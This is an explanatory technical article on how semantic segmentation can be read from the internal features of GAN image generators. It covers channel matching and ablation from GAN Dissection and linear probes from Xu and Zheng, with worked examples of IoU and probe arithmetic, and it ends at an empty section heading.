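# Semantic segmentation encoded in the features of GAN image generators

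## How a GAN draws an image, and what it means to find a segmentation inside it

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other so that one of them, the generator, learns to produce images resembling those in a training set. The design dates from 2014, and within a few years it yielded synthetic photographs of faces, bedrooms and churches that often pass for real ones. Researchers later found that the numbers a trained generator computes while producing an image also indicate which pixels belong to the bed, which to the wall and which to the window. Assigning a class to every pixel in this way is called semantic segmentation. Networks built for the task normally learn it from large sets of images that people have outlined by hand, whereas the generator is trained without any such outlines.

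### Training with one number per image

The generator starts from a latent code, a list of random numbers, and computes an image from it. The second network, the discriminator, takes an image and returns a single number, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training set. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who introduced the method, compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. If G(z) is the image made from latent code z, and D(x) the discriminator's number for image x, the two networks contend over one quantity:

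V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E is an average, over real images in the first term and over latent codes in the second. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Each round first uses a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones to move the discriminator's weights slightly in the direction that separates the two better. It then uses a new batch of latent codes to move the generator's weights slightly in the direction that makes its images score higher. In practice the generator usually maximises log D(G(z)) instead of minimising the second term, because the discriminator scores its poor early images close to zero, where the original formula gives hardly any gradient.

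With unlimited capacity, GAN training has one solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every image. Actual training may not reach it. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) lists failure to converge and "mode collapse", where the generator returns nearly the same image whatever the latent code.

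Only the discriminator receives real images. The generator learns entirely from gradients passed back through the discriminator, which measure how the discriminator's single output number would change if the generated pixels changed. Neither network receives a mask, a class label for any pixel, or a list of classes.

The generator trains without labels, but on photographs that people have already chosen and arranged. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, trained a separate generator for each scene or object category, so the bedroom generator used only photographs of bedrooms. For faces, they cropped and rotated every photograph according to the marked positions of the eyes and mouth. Neither step marks where a nose ends, but the alignment puts noses in roughly the same place in every training image, so a pixel's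 position is already a clue to its class. This may partly explain why a method does better on faces than on bedrooms.

### From latent code to picture

The generator in that 2017 work, known as ProgressiveGAN, is the simplest to follow. Its first layer turns a latent code of 512 numbers into a 4 × 4 grid with 512 numbers at each position. The output of any layer is a feature map, and a channel (many papers say "unit") is one slice of it, with a single number per position. A convolution then computes each new value as a weighted sum of the old values in the surrounding 3 × 3 block, across all channels, with the same weights at every position. A simple nonlinear function then shrinks negative values. The generator doubles the grid to 8 × 8 by copying each position into a 2 × 2 block, applies two more convolutions, and repeats these steps until the grid reaches 1024 × 1024. A last layer computes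 red, green and blue at each position as weighted sums of the remaining channels.

The coarse layers also come first in training. Karras and colleagues began with 4 × 4 images and gradually added the layers for each larger size, so the network learned large-scale structure before detail.

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which changed how the latent code enters the generator. An eight-layer mapping network converts the random input z into another list of 512 numbers, w. For each convolution layer, a learned transformation then converts w into a style, which is one scale and one offset per channel. The layer normalizes each channel to zero mean and unit variance, multiplies it by its scale and adds its offset. The 4 × 4 grid at the start is now a block of learned constants, so it no longer varies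 with the latent code. Random noise added at each layer supplies incidental detail, such as the placement of individual hairs.

A style changes a channel in the same way at every position. It can strengthen a channel whose values are high where the hair will be, but it cannot itself place the hair on the left or the right. The convolutions have to produce that arrangement.

Because each layer has its own style, one can combine the styles of some layers from one latent code with the rest from another to see what each group controls. In faces, the styles at 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 resolution controlled pose, face shape and eyeglasses. Those at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 controlled smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and the finer ones mainly controlled the colour scheme and small-scale texture. In bedrooms, the coarse styles set the camera's viewpoint, the middle ones the furniture, and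 the fine ones the colours and materials.

StyleGAN2, introduced in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019), is the generator behind many of the segmentation results. It keeps StyleGAN's mapping network and separate styles, but removes the normalisation step, which had caused blob-like flaws in the images, and instead lets each style scale the weights of its convolution. *Generative Fields* (2025) describes the result as a style vector with one number for each input channel of a convolution. StyleGAN2 also forms the final image by enlarging the colour contributions from every resolution to full size and adding them together. Its layers from 64 × 64 upwards have twice as many channels, because the smaller network had in effect been producing sharpened 512 × 512 images.

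### Masks, and how to score them

A mask is the set of pixels assigned to one class. In a bedroom, the classes may be bed, wall and window. Part segmentation labels the parts of a single object, such as nose, eyes and hair. It can be harder because, as *Repurposing GANs for One-shot Semantic Part Segmentation* (Tritrong, Rewatbowornwong and Suwajanakorn, 2021) points out, there is sometimes no visible edge between two parts, such as a nose and the face around it.

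The usual score for a mask is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels two masks share divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. If a bed covers 40 pixels of a 100-pixel image and a method marks 50 pixels as bed, 30 of them correctly, the union is 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 pixels and the IoU is 30/60, or 0.5. IoU is stricter than plain accuracy, which is 70% here because it also counts the 40 background pixels the method classified correctly. For the background, the shared area is 40 pixels and the union is 70, so the IoU is about 0.57. The mean over both classes, the mIoU, is about 0.54. Each class has equal weight in this mean, a small lamp as much as a whole wall, so poor results on rare or tiny classes can lower it a lot.

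Papers also differ in how they calculate IoU over several images. *Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (Xu and Zheng, 2021) computes a class's IoU in each image and averages the results, while *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) divides the average intersection by the average union. Suppose a class has an intersection of 90 pixels and a union of 100 in one image, and an intersection of 0 and a union of 10 in another. The first method gives 0.45 and the second gives 90/110, or 0.82. Comparing IoU figures across papers is therefore risky, even when the classes have the same names.

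A generated image comes with no true mask to compare a segmentation against. Either a person has to outline the objects in it, or a segmentation network already trained on labelled photographs has to produce the mask. Xu and Zheng used pretrained networks, one that divides faces into 15 regions and another for bedrooms and churches. A high score in such an experiment means that the segmentation agrees with the pretrained network's output, including its mistakes.

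### A vector for every pixel

A segmentation needs an answer at each pixel, but most feature maps are much smaller than the image. The common remedy has three steps. While the generator produces an image, one records the feature map of every layer. One then enlarges each map to the size of the image, filling in the new positions from their neighbours, and stacks all the enlarged maps along the channel direction. Tritrong and colleagues write this as

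F = U(a₁) ⊕ U(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ U(aₙ)

where aᵢ is the feature map of layer i, U enlarges it and ⊕ stacks. Reading F at one pixel gives that pixel's feature vector, which *HandsOff* (2022) calls a hypercolumn. Tritrong and colleagues think of it as a trace of the computation that produced the pixel, from the coarsest grid to the finest.

For a StyleGAN2 that draws faces at 1024 × 1024, the vector has 5,568 numbers:

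| Resolution | Channels per layer | Layers | Numbers per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| 8 × 8 | 512 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 16 × 16 | 512 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 32 × 32 | 512 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 64 × 64 | 512 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 128 × 128 | 256 | 2 | 512 |
| 256 × 256 | 128 | 2 | 256 |
| 512 × 512 | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 32 | 2 | 64 |

More than four fifths of these numbers come from maps of 64 × 64 or smaller, where each position covers a block of at least 16 × 16 pixels. Most of the numbers in neighbouring pixels' vectors are therefore nearly the same, and only the few hundred from the finer maps can be used to locate a sharp boundary between those pixels.

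The exact length varies with the choice of layers. *HandsOff* uses 6,080, which is what two layers at 4 × 4 would give, and *DatasetGAN* (Zhang, Ling and colleagues, 2021) uses 5,056 for the original StyleGAN. *Segmentation in Style* (2021) mostly uses a single layer instead of a stack, with either 64 × 64 positions and 512 channels or 128 × 128 positions and 256 channels, and reports no improvement from combining several layers. Stacking produces about 5.8 billion numbers for one face at full size. For this reason, *DatasetGAN* trains on a random sample of pixels from each image, and *HandsOff* limits the resolution to 512 × 512.

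### What needs evidence

It is unsurprising that a feature map contains a segmentation, because the later layers compute the image from that map, so it must already determine whatever the image shows. Bau and colleagues say that information about any visible class is certainly present, and that the open question is how the network encodes it. The same argument applies to the latent code of a ProgressiveGAN. Its 512 numbers determine the whole picture, so anyone could get a mask from them by running the generator and passing the image to a good segmentation network. A good mask obtained this way would be evidence only that the segmentation network works well.

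The interesting property is therefore how easily the segmentation can be read from the features. Researchers measure this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the features of a network whose own weights stay fixed. DatasetGAN's classifiers are probes, since training them sends no gradients back into StyleGAN. A linear probe, the most restricted kind in common use, gives each class one weight per feature, adds up the weighted features at a pixel, and picks the class with the largest sum. For 15 facial regions and 5,568 features, it has 83,520 weights, while the generator has tens of millions. It classifies each pixel using only that pixel's features. If it can distinguish a white pillow from a white wall, those features must already encode the difference, which the pixel's three colour values would not be enough to do.

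The weaker the probe, the stronger the evidence its success provides about the features. A probe with several convolution layers can combine features from neighbouring positions to work out shapes, so its masks may partly reflect the probe's own computation. Xu and Zheng, whose linear extractor is the best-known test of this sort, compared it with two nonlinear ones. They deliberately left out a full segmentation network on top of the generator because, they argued, its success would not show how the features encode the classes. If a probe needs only a handful of labelled images, the features must already separate the classes well, and the labels mainly serve to name them.

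Researchers call the segmentation "emergent" because the training objective does not involve segments, yet training produces features from which a simple rule recovers them. The word does not imply that the ability appears suddenly, as it sometimes does in writing about large language models, or that the generator computes a finished mask internally. The names and boundaries of the classes still come from whoever labeled the probe's examples or trained the segmenter.

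Even if a probe can easily extract a segmentation from the features, the generator may not use that information. For example, a channel could have high values wherever there are trees but play no part in drawing them. Testing this requires an intervention, which means changing the features and observing how the image changes. Bau and colleagues did this by setting chosen channels to zero and measuring how much of the object disappeared.

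## Single channels that match objects, and what happens when they are switched off

To find the channels to switch off, such as those that draw trees, Bau and colleagues compared every channel in a layer with every class that a pretrained segmenter could label. They used ProgressiveGANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms, to produce 256 × 256 images. The segmenter, trained on hand-labelled scene photographs from ADE20K, covered 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Because a channel might match only part of an object, Bau and colleagues also split each object's bounding box into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a separate class.

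### Matching a channel to a class

A channel in the fourth layer of such a generator holds only 64 numbers, on an 8 × 8 grid. Enlarged to the size of the image, it looks like a blurred heat map. Keeping only the pixels above some threshold turns the heat map into a mask, and the score is the IoU between this mask and the segmenter's:

IoU(u, c) = E|(r↑ᵤ > t) ∧ s_c(x)| / E|(r↑ᵤ > t) ∨ s_c(x)|

Here r↑ᵤ is the enlarged channel u, t is the threshold, and s_c(x) is the segmenter's mask for class c in image x. ∧ keeps the pixels in both masks, ∨ keeps those in at least one, and the bars count them. E averages over images made from random latent codes.

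Each combination of channel and class has its own threshold, which is the same for every image. Bau and colleagues used a separate set of images to find the threshold that maximises the ratio I/H. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in one mask reduces the uncertainty about whether it is in the other. H is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each mask determines the other.

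Suppose tables cover 20% of all pixels. At a high threshold, the channel's mask also covers 20%, and three quarters of the mask lies on tables. I is then 0.29 bits and H is 1.15 bits, a ratio of 0.25. At a lower threshold, the mask covers 40% and includes every table pixel, but half of it lies on other things, and the ratio falls to 0.23. The method would choose the high threshold, which here also gives the higher IoU, 0.6 against 0.5.

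Each channel is labelled with the class it matches best. In the third layer of the dining-room generator, channel 65 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34 over 1,000 images. In the fourth layer of the living-room generator, channel 37 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The tables differed in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, so channel 65 was not simply responding to a colour or a texture. If the channel's mask and the table mask are the same size, an IoU of 0.34 means that the channel's mask covers only about half of the table pixels. In the dining-room layer, 31 of the 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room layer, 65 of the 512 matched sofas.

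### Which layers, scenes and generators

Bau (2021), in *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks*, his doctoral thesis, gives the number of matching channels in four layers of the living-room generator:

| Layer | Grid | Channels | Matching objects | Matching parts | Matching materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 4 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 × 8 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 |
| 7 | 32 × 32 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 |
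| 10 | 64 × 64 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 |

Both matches in the first layer are for the top half of the ceiling. In the fourth layer, nearly half of the channels match something, and layers 4 to 6 have the widest variety of classes. From layer 10 on, most channels correspond to materials, edges and colours, although some still match objects. The "parts" are mostly halves of bounding boxes, so a typical part channel matches the top of a sofa rather than a cushion or an armrest.

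The rule behind these counts is lenient. A channel matches a class if its IoU is above 0.05 and its mask classifies more than 75% of pixels correctly. Two unrelated masks that each cover a tenth of the image would pass this rule, because they will overlap by chance in 1% of the image, giving an IoU of 0.053 and an accuracy of 82%. It is somewhat reassuring that only 2 of the 512 channels in the first layer passed.

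Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against people's judgement. For each of the 512 channels in the fourth layer of a living-room generator, they showed crowd workers the image patches where the channel was most active and asked for a word or two describing them. For 201 channels, at least half of the answers were the same word. The automatic method had a label for 154 of these channels, and in a second round most raters accepted 149 of those labels. The other five failed because the workers saw fewer images than the method used. One channel, for example, marked mostly sofas in the workers' 20 images but mostly ceilings in the method's 1,000. If this was the generator in the table, which has 245 matches in its fourth layer, then about 90 channels received a label even though people did not agree on a word for them, and those matches are the least reliable.

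The matched classes depend on the training photographs. The kitchen generator had channels for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and the conference-room generator had separate channels for people's heads and bodies. In the church generator, the best tree channel had an IoU of 0.32, a grass channel had 0.25, and a dome channel had 0.07, barely above the limit.

Bau and colleagues compared three versions of the bedroom generator and found more matching channels in the better ones. They measured quality by sliced Wasserstein distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. The basic version had a distance of 7.60 and 167 matching channels in its fourth layer. The second version gave the discriminator a measure of how much the images in a batch vary, which lowered the distance to 6.48 and raised the count to 189. The third also normalized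 the generator's feature vector at each position, and had a distance of 4.01 and 226 matching channels. From the first version to the second, the number of channels matching whole objects fell from 74 to 55, so the growth came from channels matching parts. The best bed channel's IoU fell from 0.18 to 0.11, then rose to 0.29 in the third version. With only three generators the trend is suggestive at most, but it agrees with results from a single training run, during which the number of matching channels, the number of classes and the average IoU all rose.

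### Forcing channels to zero or to a constant

Matching does not show whether a channel helps to draw the trees it follows. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* that the channel's values are computed before the image exists, so it cannot be detecting a tree already in the picture. Later layers could still ignore those values, and the interventions test whether they do.

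Let r be the feature map of one layer and f the layers after it, so that the image is x = f(r). Now take a set of channels U and a set of positions P in the feature map. *Ablation* sets those channels to zero at those positions, and *insertion* sets them to constants k. Everything else in r keeps its value:

x_a = f(0, rest of r)

x_i = f(k, rest of r)

The constant for each channel is its average value at places where the class appears. For doors, k is thus the typical state of the chosen channels where the generator draws a door. The segmenter then labels both new images, and the difference is the average causal effect (ACE) of the channels U on class c:

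δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

This time E averages over positions as well as images. To compare rare classes with common ones, Bau and colleagues divide the result by the share of pixels the class normally covers. If trees normally cover 10% of the tested area, 24% after insertion and 4% after ablation, the effect is 20 percentage points, or 2.0 after the division. Because the measure combines the two interventions, a set of channels could score well if inserting it adds many trees, even if ablating it removes few. Ablation alone is a better test of whether the generator depends on those channels.

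Trying every set of channels is impossible, as there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 from 512. Bau and colleagues instead gave each channel u a weight αᵤ between 0 and 1, which determines how strongly they intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the channel by 1 − αᵤ, and partial insertion replaces it with αᵤkᵤ + (1 − αᵤ)rᵤ. They then searched for the weights that minimise

−δ + λ‖α‖

where the second term penalises large weights and so favours a small set of channels, and λ sets how much that counts.

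The search starts from the matching scores, with each channel's initial weight set to its IoU with the class divided by the highest IoU of any channel. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights over many random images and positions, keeping them between 0 and 1. For a rare class, most positions are useless because the class won't appear there whatever the weights are, as with a door in the sky. Half of the sampled positions therefore already contain the class, and the other half lack it but would gain it if every channel in the layer were set to its constant. The 20 channels with the largest final weights form the set.

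### Removing trees, chairs and windows

In the church generator, Bau and colleagues switched off 5, 10 and then 20 tree channels across the whole feature map. The trees became fewer and smaller while the buildings remained. Channels chosen for their causal effect removed more trees than the same number chosen by IoU, so the channel that best matches a class is not always the one that contributes most to generating it.

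In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues ranked the channels of the fourth layer by their IoU with trees and set the top 20, about 4% of the layer, to zero. Across 10,000 images, this removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. Almost half remained, so other channels must contribute to trees as well.

The loss of trees probably isn't just a result of general damage from zeroing 20 channels, because a separate experiment found that the generator can lose 20 random channels with little harm to realism. Bau and colleagues first ablated 20 channels that were highest in images with visible flaws. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), another measure of how far generated images are from real ones, fell from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random channels instead left it at 43.17. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short account of the same work, gives different values but the same pattern: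 52.87 before ablation, 32.11 without the flaw-related channels and 52.27 without random ones. This control did not measure the number of tree pixels.

After ablation, walls and windows often appeared where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau finds this surprising because training compares only visible pixels. He likens it to a story by the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin about a man who loses the brain cells for his mother and can no longer describe her, but can still talk about the red dress she wore. The 2020 study concludes that the generator had computed more of the building than the picture needed. The later layers may instead fill in a plausible wall once the feature map no longer encodes a tree. Trees and buildings are separable in the fourth layer under both explanations, but only the first implies that the features contained a hidden building before the tree was removed.

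Other objects were harder to remove. In the conference-room generator, ablating 20 channels per class erased most of the pixels for people, curtains and windows over 1,000 images, but it made tables and chairs smaller and sparser and rarely eliminated them. Difficulty also depended on the scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. In some scenes, windows shrank or a painting replaced them.

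Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when the scene rarely occurs without it. Conference rooms usually have chairs, for example, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. Another possible explanation is that the tests removed too few channels. Each test removed exactly 20, so a class spread over 60 would survive in any scene. Ablating larger sets, or sets in several layers at once, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

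### Doors that appear only on buildings

Insertion, by contrast, tests whether the channels are enough to produce an object. Bau and colleagues took 20 door channels from the fourth layer of the church generator and set them to their door values at a single position. On a building, this often produced a door whose size, orientation and material suited the wall, even though the inserted values were the same every time. It worked best where there was already a window, and an existing door could grow larger. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree.

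In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues repeated the test at every position in 10,000 images, forcing the door channels to a high value. They again found it nearly impossible to put a door in a tree or the sky. They also tracked the change through the later layers, dividing it in each channel by that channel's usual magnitude. The change grew until layer 12. It affected the last feature map more near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers amplify or suppress the same signal according to what surrounds it. How they do so remained an open question in the 2018 study.

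A pixel's class depends on both the channel values and their surroundings, so a high value in the door channels does not always indicate a door. In ordinary images it usually does, because the generator seldom produces high door values in places such as the sky. If someone forces those values high in the sky, a segmentation based on the door channels alone will label a door that the picture does not contain.

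### How much of a segmentation one channel holds

The interventions show that some of the channels that match an object also help to produce it, which matching alone could not establish. Switching these channels off affects the object but leaves its neighbours in place. However, the channels are poor segmentations of the objects they match.

Low resolution causes much of the trouble. Although the fourth layer has the most matches, each number in it corresponds to a block of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished image, which is too coarse to follow the edge of a sofa. Later layers have finer grids, but fewer of their channels match whole objects.

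Single channels also miss many instances of their class. The 2020 study used channel 314 of a kitchen generator to predict whether an image would contain a large window, one covering more than 5% of the picture. The best simple rule was a threshold on the channel's highest value. On 800 images with large windows and 800 without, it was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Large windows often appeared when the channel was inactive, presumably because other channels produced them.

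Because the classes come from the segmenter, a count of matching channels can miss patterns that people see at once. In the comparison with crowd workers, the workers agreed on a description for 47 channels that had no confident automatic label. One of these channels consistently marked the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, for which the segmenter has no class.

The segmenter is also not very accurate. In the 2020 study, its mean IoU was 23.4% for objects and 28.8% for parts, though these averages cover hundreds of classes, many of them rare, and it is probably more accurate on beds and trees. It does worse on distorted pictures. With an older and less realistic bedroom generator, it labeled sky, ground and buildings in indoor scenes, and many of these labels disappeared when Bau and colleagues left out the channels that were highest in unrealistic images. The same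 segmenter is also used both to select the causal channels and to measure their effect, so a systematic error would affect both steps. This is a minor concern for trees, because anyone can see in the pictures that they disappear, but it is more serious for small or unusual classes.

Scores are also hard to compare between the two studies. In 2020 Bau and colleagues kept the top 1% of each channel's values instead of searching for the best threshold. A mask that covers 1% of all pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.10 with a class that covers 10%. The researchers lowered the minimum IoU for a match to 0.04, but the highest possible IoU is still lower for large objects.

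Most importantly, the matching procedure uses one channel at a time. The living-room generator has 65 channels for sofas in a single layer. If one of them misses a sofa pixel, the pixel may still be identifiable from the others, or from a channel for the floor or the wall. A linear probe can use this information because it takes a weighted sum of all the channels.

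## Linear classifiers on the features of every layer

Xu and Zheng fitted a linear probe of this kind, which they call the linear semantic extractor, to nine generators. It uses the features of every layer except the one that outputs the image. Bau and colleagues compared three bedroom generators, and in the best one, the channel that best matched beds had an IoU of 0.29. The extractor reaches 0.70 for beds in images from another ProgressiveGAN that generates bedrooms. The two studies used different segmenters and averaged IoU differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

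### From feature maps to class scores

Suppose the generator has N layers and there are m classes. Layer i produces a feature map xᵢ. The extractor has a table of weights Tᵢ for that layer, with one row per class and one column per channel. Multiplying Tᵢ by the channel values at a grid position gives m scores for that position. The extractor enlarges each layer's grid of scores to the size of the image and adds them up:

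S = u₁(T₁x₁) + u₂(T₂x₂) + … + u_{N−1}(T_{N−1}x_{N−1})

where uᵢ is the enlargement for layer i. Each pixel then gets the class with the highest total.

This formula scores the small grids first and enlarges the scores. The per-pixel feature vector reverses the order, since it enlarges the features first. For a linear probe, both orders give the same result. Enlarging computes each new value as a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. If a pixel lies a fraction α of the way across the square between them and a fraction β of the way down, its value is

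u(x) = (1 − β)[(1 − α)x₁₁ + αx₁₂] + β[(1 − α)x₂₁ + αx₂₂]

If Tx replaces x at all four corners, T appears once in every term and one can take it outside the brackets, so u(Tx) = T·u(x). The whole extractor therefore reduces to

S = T·X

where T places the tables T₁ to T_{N−1} side by side and X is the stack of enlarged feature maps. At any pixel, the scores are T times that pixel's feature vector.

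The equivalence saves a lot of memory, since 15 scores per pixel come to about 16 million numbers for one face, compared with 5.8 billion for the stack. It holds only if nothing nonlinear comes between the two steps. Choosing the winning class is nonlinear, so it has to come after the enlargement. If the extractor chose a class at each position of an 8 × 8 grid and then enlarged the result, the mask would consist of large square blocks.

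A small example shows how coarse and fine layers combine. The image is a single row of four pixels, and the two classes are bed and wall. The first layer has two positions and two channels: A, with the values 3 and 0, and B, with the values 0 and 3. The second layer has four positions and one channel, C, with the values 0, 0, 2 and 0. The bed score is A + C and the wall score is B, so the table T has the rows (1, 0, 1) for bed and (0, 1, 0) for wall.

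| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, enlarged | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, enlarged | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Bed score | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Wall score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Class | bed | bed | bed | wall |

Without channel C, the third pixel would be labeled wall, by a score of 2 to 1. The coarse layer puts the bed on the left, and the fine layer moves its edge by one pixel. Computing the scores before enlarging the layers gives the same totals. The first layer's bed scores of 3 and 0 enlarge to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and adding the second layer's scores of 0, 0, 2 and 0 gives 3, 2, 3 and 0.

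### One direction and one cone per class

Each row of T is a direction in the space of feature vectors. The extractor adds no constant to its scores, so doubling a pixel's feature vector doubles every score and leaves the highest-scoring class unchanged. The vectors of one class therefore fill a cone with its tip at the origin. Vectors scaled to length 1 lie on a sphere, which the cones divide into one convex region per class. For a StyleGAN2 face generator, the feature vectors have 5,568 dimensions and the sphere has 15 regions.

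The length of each row affects the score, so a vector is not always assigned to the class whose direction is closest. In the example, the vector (2, 2.5, 1) is closer to the wall direction (42°) than to the bed direction (51°), but its bed score is higher, 3 against 2.5, because the bed row is longer. Training can adjust the boundaries between classes by changing these lengths.

### Labels, training and two nonlinear rivals

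Xu and Zheng used published ProgressiveGAN, StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 generators, with separate versions of each for faces, bedrooms and churches. The faces were 1024 × 1024 pixels and the other images 256 × 256. They made 51,200 images with each generator, recorded the feature maps, and labelled every pixel with a pretrained segmenter. They used another 10,000 generated images as the test set.

For faces, they trained a UNet, a common type of segmentation network, on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 hand-labelled face photographs. They reduced its 19 classes to 15 by merging left and right eyes, ears and eyebrows, and by counting necklaces as neck. For bedrooms and churches, they used DeepLabV3, another segmentation network, already trained on the 150 classes of ADE20K.

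Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pixel is

log(exp S₁ + … + exp S_m) − S_y

where y is the segmenter's class. In the example above, the third pixel has a bed score of 3 and a wall score of 2. If bed is the right class, the loss is 0.31. For the first pixel, with scores of 3 and 0, it is only 0.05. Gradient descent adjusts T to lower the average loss. The loss is convex in T, so the search cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Memorisation is not a plausible explanation for a high score either, since the face extractor has only 83,520 weights and the 10,000 test images are new to it.

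Xu and Zheng reasoned that if the generator encodes classes linearly, a nonlinear extractor should do hardly any better, so they built two for comparison. NSE-1 passes each feature map through three 3 × 3 convolutions with a nonlinear function between them, then enlarges and adds the results as the linear extractor does. Its scores at one position can depend on a 7 × 7 block of neighbours. NSE-2 works from coarse to fine, like a small generator. It repeatedly enlarges and convolves an internal map, each time adding features from the generator's next layer.

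### Linear and nonlinear scores

The table gives the mIoU on the test images, in percent. The last column gives the linear extractor's shortfall relative to the better of the two alternatives, as Xu and Zheng report it.

| Generator | Images | Linear | NSE-1 | NSE-2 | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressiveGAN | Faces | 65.5 | 66.5 | 65.9 | 1.6% |
| ProgressiveGAN | Bedrooms | 33.2 | 34.3 | 30.7 | 3.2% |
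| ProgressiveGAN | Churches | 51.3 | 53.0 | 49.5 | 3.2% |
| StyleGAN | Faces | 69.1 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 1.9% |
| StyleGAN | Bedrooms | 39.9 | 43.3 | 38.9 | 7.8% |
| StyleGAN | Churches | 35.4 | 37.8 | 34.0 | 6.3% |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 79.7 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 1.7% |
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 53.9 | 55.8 | 52.1 | 3.4% |
| StyleGAN2 | Churches | 37.7 | 38.7 | 35.3 | 2.6% |

NSE-1 always scores higher than the linear extractor, but usually by only one or two percentage points. Xu and Zheng conclude that a well-trained GAN encodes the classes linearly. The small gap supports this conclusion for the main regions of an image. On StyleGAN2's bedroom images, the linear extractor scores 90.9% for beds and 91.3% for walls, compared with 91.8% and 92.2% for NSE-1.

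The nonlinear extractor sometimes has a larger advantage on thin or scattered objects. In StyleGAN bedrooms, it raises the score for ceiling lights from 11.0% to 24.1% and for fans from 18.2% to 27.8%. On StyleGAN2 faces, it raises the score for earrings from 22.8% to 34.0%. The features of such objects may require a nonlinear rule, or NSE-1 may benefit from using neighbouring positions, which the linear extractor cannot do. Testing a nonlinear extractor that reads one pixel at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

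NSE-2 is less informative. It scores below the linear extractor in every bedroom and church comparison, mostly because it misses rare classes. In ProgressiveGAN bedrooms, it scores slightly higher than the linear extractor on beds (71.4% against 70.3%) but much lower on lights (0.0% against 15.6%). All three extractors had the same training schedule. Their scores levelled off, but a more flexible network may need different settings, so the gaps in the table are a minimum estimate of what a nonlinear probe could add.

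The table's scores can't be used to rank the generators because the lists of classes differ. ProgressiveGAN churches score 51.3% over six classes, and StyleGAN2 churches 37.7% over eleven. The three church lists share five classes: building, sky, tree, road and grass. On these five, the linear extractor averages 57.4% for ProgressiveGAN, 60.2% for StyleGAN and 66.1% for StyleGAN2. The newer generators score higher, although this may be partly because the segmenter is more consistent on their more realistic images.

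### Missing, rare and small classes

The class lists differ because of how Xu and Zheng chose them. They first trained all three extractors on the full 150 classes, then kept a class only if at least one extractor had an IoU above 10% for it. That left 16 classes for StyleGAN2 bedrooms and 11 for StyleGAN2 churches. It makes sense to leave out classes that do not occur in such images, which is most of the 150. But the rule also removes any class that does occur but that all three extractors segment poorly, and a test of the claim should count those failures. If four such classes with an IoU of 5% had stayed in the church list, the mean would have been 29.0% instead of 37.7%. Xu mentions in his master's thesis, *Semantic Controllable Image Generation in Few-shot Settings* (2021), that he tried selecting classes by how often they occur, which would have avoided this problem, but he found that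 it did not work well.

Even among the remaining classes, the scores vary widely. In StyleGAN2 churches, sky scores 97.5%, building 88.0% and tree 76.3%, while the other eight classes, including people (17.6%), cars (12.8%) and plants (8.3%), average 19%. NSE-1 does no better on people or cars, so linearity is not the main reason for their low scores. The generator may render them poorly, or the segmenter may label them inconsistently.

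On StyleGAN2 faces, ten classes score above 80%, including skin, nose, eyes, lips and hair. Clothes score 72.5%, eyeglasses 69.9%, earrings 22.8% and hats 11.1%. On StyleGAN faces, hats score 0.0%. Eyes and lips are small but appear in almost every face and in nearly the same place, whereas hats are large but rare and vary in shape and colour, so size alone does not explain the differences in score.

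Averaging IoU image by image can also lower the scores of rare classes. Xu and Zheng leave out an image only if neither mask has any pixel of the class, so a few stray hat pixels in a picture without a hat count as an IoU of zero. Suppose 5 of 100 images contain a hat and the extractor segments each of those with an IoU of 0.9. If either mask has stray hat pixels in 35 of the other images, the average is 4.5/40, or 11%. The extractor may recognise real hats much better than its score suggests, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

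The face results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. The 14 published class scores for StyleGAN2 average 76.4%. The missing fifteenth class is background, and even a perfect score for it would raise the mean only to 78.0%, below the reported mean of 79.7%. The other two face generators show the same pattern. The difference is too small to change the conclusion, but it means that the class scores and the reported means come from different calculations or runs.

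### Agreement with a second segmenter

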